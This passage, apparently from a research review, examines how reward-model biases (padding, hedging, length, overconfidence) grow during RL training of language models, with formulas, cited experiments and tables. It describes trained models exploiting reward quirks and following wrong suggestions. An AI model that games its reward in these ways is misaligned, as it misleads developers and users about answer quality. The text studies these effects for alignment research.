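A single function can therefore reasonably summarise which texts or systems an evaluator prefers overall, as long as the mix of prompts stays the same. It is a less reliable basis for a threshold or a point of subjective equality, because both depend on choices between close answers, which Brocai and Becker can safely discount. An average over prompts is also a poor predictor of the evaluator's next choice. In the padding example, when the answers are equally good, the evaluator chooses the padded one half the time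 across prompts, but its choice on any particular prompt is almost certain.

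## Do these measurements predict what a model trained on the reward will do?

A forced-choice test measures a reward model on pairs of answers that a tester has chosen. During training, the language model writes the answers, and as it learns to score higher, its answers can become unlike any in the test pairs. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* that standard Bradley-Terry reward models are prone to this problem because they generalise poorly to unfamiliar inputs.

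### How a small lean can grow

Training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If training found the best balance between score and penalty, the new probability of an answer y would be

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(R(y)/κ)

where π₀(y) is its probability under the starting model, R(y) is its score and κ is the strength of the penalty.

Suppose polite padding adds 0.5 points to the score of any answer, while the reward model's other quirks add errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. Between two equally good answers, the reward model picks the padded one only 57% of the time, so a tester might dismiss the bias. But if the language model starts out padding 10% of its answers and κ is 0.1, then according to the formula, training multiplies the odds of padding by e⁵, or about 148, and the share rises to 94%. The errors' standard deviation is four times the bonus for padding,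 but the errors affect padded and plain answers alike, so they can't produce a general habit unless they have a common cause that the language model can learn.

### Training on grouped scores

*Discretizing Reward Models* tested this with a bias that the researchers planted. In most of the preference pairs used to train the reward model, one answer followed precise instructions and the other didn't. In the rest, both answers were equally correct and the label favoured the one with hedging words such as "possibly". The researchers trained one reward model on a 90–10 mixture of the two kinds of pair and another on an 80–20 mixture, then trained language models on the reward models' scores.

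Instruction following improved at first, then got worse. With 20% hedging pairs, the language model also hedged more and more. By step 112, its answer to a riddle had "possibly" in sentence after sentence. Grouping the scores into levels limited the hedging and preserved instruction following. Clipping the most extreme scores worked well with 10% hedging pairs but failed badly with 20%.

The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), helps explain why grouping scores matters. The language model writes several answers to each prompt, and GRPO rewards each answer according to how many standard deviations its score is above the average for that prompt. If eight equally good answers score between 5.0 and 5.4, the training signal is as strong as if the gaps between them were several points. Grouping removes this signal when it gives all eight answers the same score.

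The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with four public reward models, on 30,000 maths and instruction prompts and 30,000 ordinary user requests. They used two penalty strengths and three random seeds, and tested the trained models on IFEval (precise instructions), GSM8K (grade-school maths) and MATH (harder maths). Before training, the model scored 77.5% on IFEval, 77.3% on GSM8K and 47.2% on MATH.

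*Discretizing Reward Models* reports that grouped scores did better than the original scores by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons, with no clear difference in the other 14. Ten wins and no losses would be unlikely by chance, although the comparisons are not independent, because each trained model was evaluated on all three tests. The 14 unclear comparisons include a large drop on MATH with Skywork V2 and the stronger penalty, where average accuracy was 51.6% with the original scores and 33.4% with grouped ones, because the model from one of the three runs answered the examples in the prompt instead of the question.

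Measurements on fixed pairs may predict such gains, but four reward models are too few to establish a relationship. On these pairs, grouping raised specificity, the share of equally good pairs treated as ties, by only 5 points for Skywork V2, compared with 10 to 37 points for the other three reward models. Skywork V2 also benefited least from grouping in training.

### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

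Features of answers tend to go together, which makes it harder to predict the effect of removing a bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* works out a simple case in which the score is a weighted sum of features, and the features follow a normal distribution in the starting model's answers. At the best balance of score and penalty, the average of feature j shifts by

(1/κ) · Σₖ Cⱼₖwₖ

where wₖ is the weight of feature k in the score and Cⱼₖ is the covariance of features j and k in the starting model's answers. A feature can therefore drift even if its own weight is zero.

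Suppose length and confidence each have a weight of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and κ is 1. Longer answers hedge more, so the two features have a correlation of −0.5. Training raises both by 0.25. If a developer removes the weight on length, training instead lowers length by 0.25 and raises confidence by 0.5, twice as much as before. With a correlation of +0.5, the same correction would reduce the rise in confidence from 0.75 to 0.5.

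The same researchers looked for such an effect in practice by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on scores from a Skywork reward model, minus a length penalty. They used four random seeds at each setting and ran each for 600 steps.

| | Before training | No length penalty | 4 points per 100 tokens | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
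| Accuracy on TriviaQA (factual questions) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

With the larger penalty, the model's answers became shorter, more confident and less accurate on factual questions. Its confidence also became a worse guide to whether it was right. Its tendency to give in when a user objected did not clearly change. With the smaller penalty, the changes in confidence and accuracy could be due to chance.

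*Reward Bias Substitution* interprets this as pressure moving from length to confidence, since reward models and length penalties both discourage hedging. But confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, and the study didn't test whether the reward model's preference for confidence caused either change. Training without a penalty had lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, so the larger penalty did much more than cancel an existing bias. The experiment also used only one reward model, one language model and one set of training prompts.

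The paper proves more generally that no score calculated on fixed pairs can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias to another feature, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. In the proof, the reward model, the correction and the test pairs stay the same, and only the starting language model varies, which is much like changing the correlation in the example above.

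Best-of-N selection tests a reward model with less compute than full training. A language model writes N answers, and the one the reward model scores highest is selected. The researchers used this method to retest two published corrections for length bias. One had reduced the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across a pooled set of answers. But best-of-N selects among answers to the same prompt, and among those the correlation became negative for all four recent reward models. For three of them, it was further from zero than before the correction. The other, a linear correction by Fein and colleagues, did better and improved the selected answers for four of five reward models.

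### How well accuracy has predicted training results

In 2024, Frick and colleagues compared nine reward models by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each. The language model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model chose among them. The researchers then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on chosen and rejected answers. Chatbot Arena users compared the trained models in 12,190 blind votes.

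Frick and colleagues found that accuracy on human preferences predicted the trained models' ratings better than the other measures of agreement with people that they tried. In their published figures for hard prompts, a reward model's accuracy correlated at 0.71 with the rating of the model trained with it. Accuracy in a reward model's weakest categories was a better predictor than average accuracy, with a correlation of up to 0.80, perhaps because a language model can exploit any weak area. With nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval around 0.80 runs from about 0.29 to 0.96. Training with the largest reward model, Nemotron-4-340B, produced the lowest-rated model, whose rating fell from 1178 points to 1172.

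DPO makes such predictions easier, because the reward model judges only answers from the starting model. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes a study by Wen and colleagues that suggests prediction gets harder when the language model can search for new answers. They trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the outcome of best-of-N selection, but 0.61 with the outcome of PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

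The same paper cites a comparison by Ivison and colleagues in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest language model. This is weak evidence because the results came from single runs and differed by at most 1.2 points. The paper also cites RewardBench 2, which found that high scores can fail to carry over to PPO when the reward model and the language model come from different lineages.

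### Accurate scores that teach slowly

Training on even a perfectly accurate reward model can be slow if its scores are too close together. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on training time that scales as the variance of the scores to the power −1/3, so an eightfold drop in variance doubles the bound. The variance is taken over answers the language model is likely to write, so it depends on both the language model and the reward model.

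In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues used the scores of one reward model, ArmoRM, as a proxy for true quality. They trained other reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, using different mixtures of answers from the language model and from an existing dataset. They also made a version of ArmoRM's scores that kept the same ranking but had smaller gaps between scores. The table shows some of these reward models, with all scores normalised to a common scale.

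| Source of the scores | Variance | Accuracy on the language model's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on the language model's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Reward model trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Reward model trained on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True scores | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True scores with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

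The version with smaller gaps improved true quality much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's answers. Including the artificial low-variance version partly accounts for the negative correlation. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. At first, some less accurate reward models even improved true quality more than the true scores did, but quality levelled off sooner with them and could eventually fall.

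Forced-choice tests can't distinguish the reward models in the last two rows of the table. Both would make the same choice on every pair, and so have the same threshold and point of subjective equality, but they train a language model at different speeds. Best-of-N selection doesn't have this problem because it uses only the ranking. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

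### The source of the variance

*Discretizing Reward Models* argues that the source of the variance matters more than its amount. Differences in score between better and worse answers help the language model learn, while differences between equally good answers teach it irrelevant habits. If quality q and a feature f are independent, the variance of a score w_q·q + w_f·f is

w_q²·Var(q) + w_f²·Var(f)

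Suppose quality q and length f each have a variance of 1. Two reward models can have the same total variance, with 80% of it coming from quality in one and 80% from length in the other. By the earlier formula, training on the first would raise quality twice as much as length, and training on the second would do the reverse.

Razin and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Of the four public reward models they tested, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance and led to the largest increase in its own scores. But it was inaccurate, and true quality did not rise to match. High variance speeds up learning, but what the model learns depends on where the variance comes from. Razin and colleagues' main experiments used RLOO, which normally doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. The amount of variance may matter less with GRPO, which does.

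Removing too much variance also removes differences the model could learn from. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends graded rewards over pass-or-fail ones on hard problems, because two wrong attempts can then get different scores and the model can still learn from them. However, in one of its examples, a graded reward stayed at 0.50 while accuracy fell. Grouping has to merge equally good answers without merging a poor attempt with a slightly better one.

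### Forecasting drift before training

None of these studies measured a reward model's thresholds and feature trade-offs before training and then compared them with the trained model's drift. The closest experiment is by Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, who tracked an untargeted habit during training. For a habit that an observer can score from the answer alone, the change in its average level after one update is

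ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

where s is how strongly an answer shows the habit and ω is the answer's new probability divided by its old one. This is a form of the Price equation from evolutionary biology.

Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time in training, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. The sum of the covariances closely matched the measured change. But ω is known only after an update, so the equation can't forecast drift.

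The reward in this experiment had no feature bias, because it was the same for a correct answer whether or not that answer matched the suggestion. A forced-choice test would not have revealed a problem. The habit of following suggestions grew because doing so often led to a correct answer.

A forecast therefore needs measurements of both the reward model and the language model. A tester could build pairs from the language model's own answers, then use forced choices to estimate how the reward model trades each feature against quality. The tester would also measure the spread of the reward model's scores and how the features vary together in those answers. The tester could then use the covariance formula to predict which features should rise and in what proportion, and test the prediction by training with several reward models and penalty strengths.

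The threshold would give a separate prediction. If a reward model barely distinguishes a complete water shut-off notice from one missing a single fact, a language model trained on it gains little reward for including the last fact, so its notices should stop improving while they are still incomplete.
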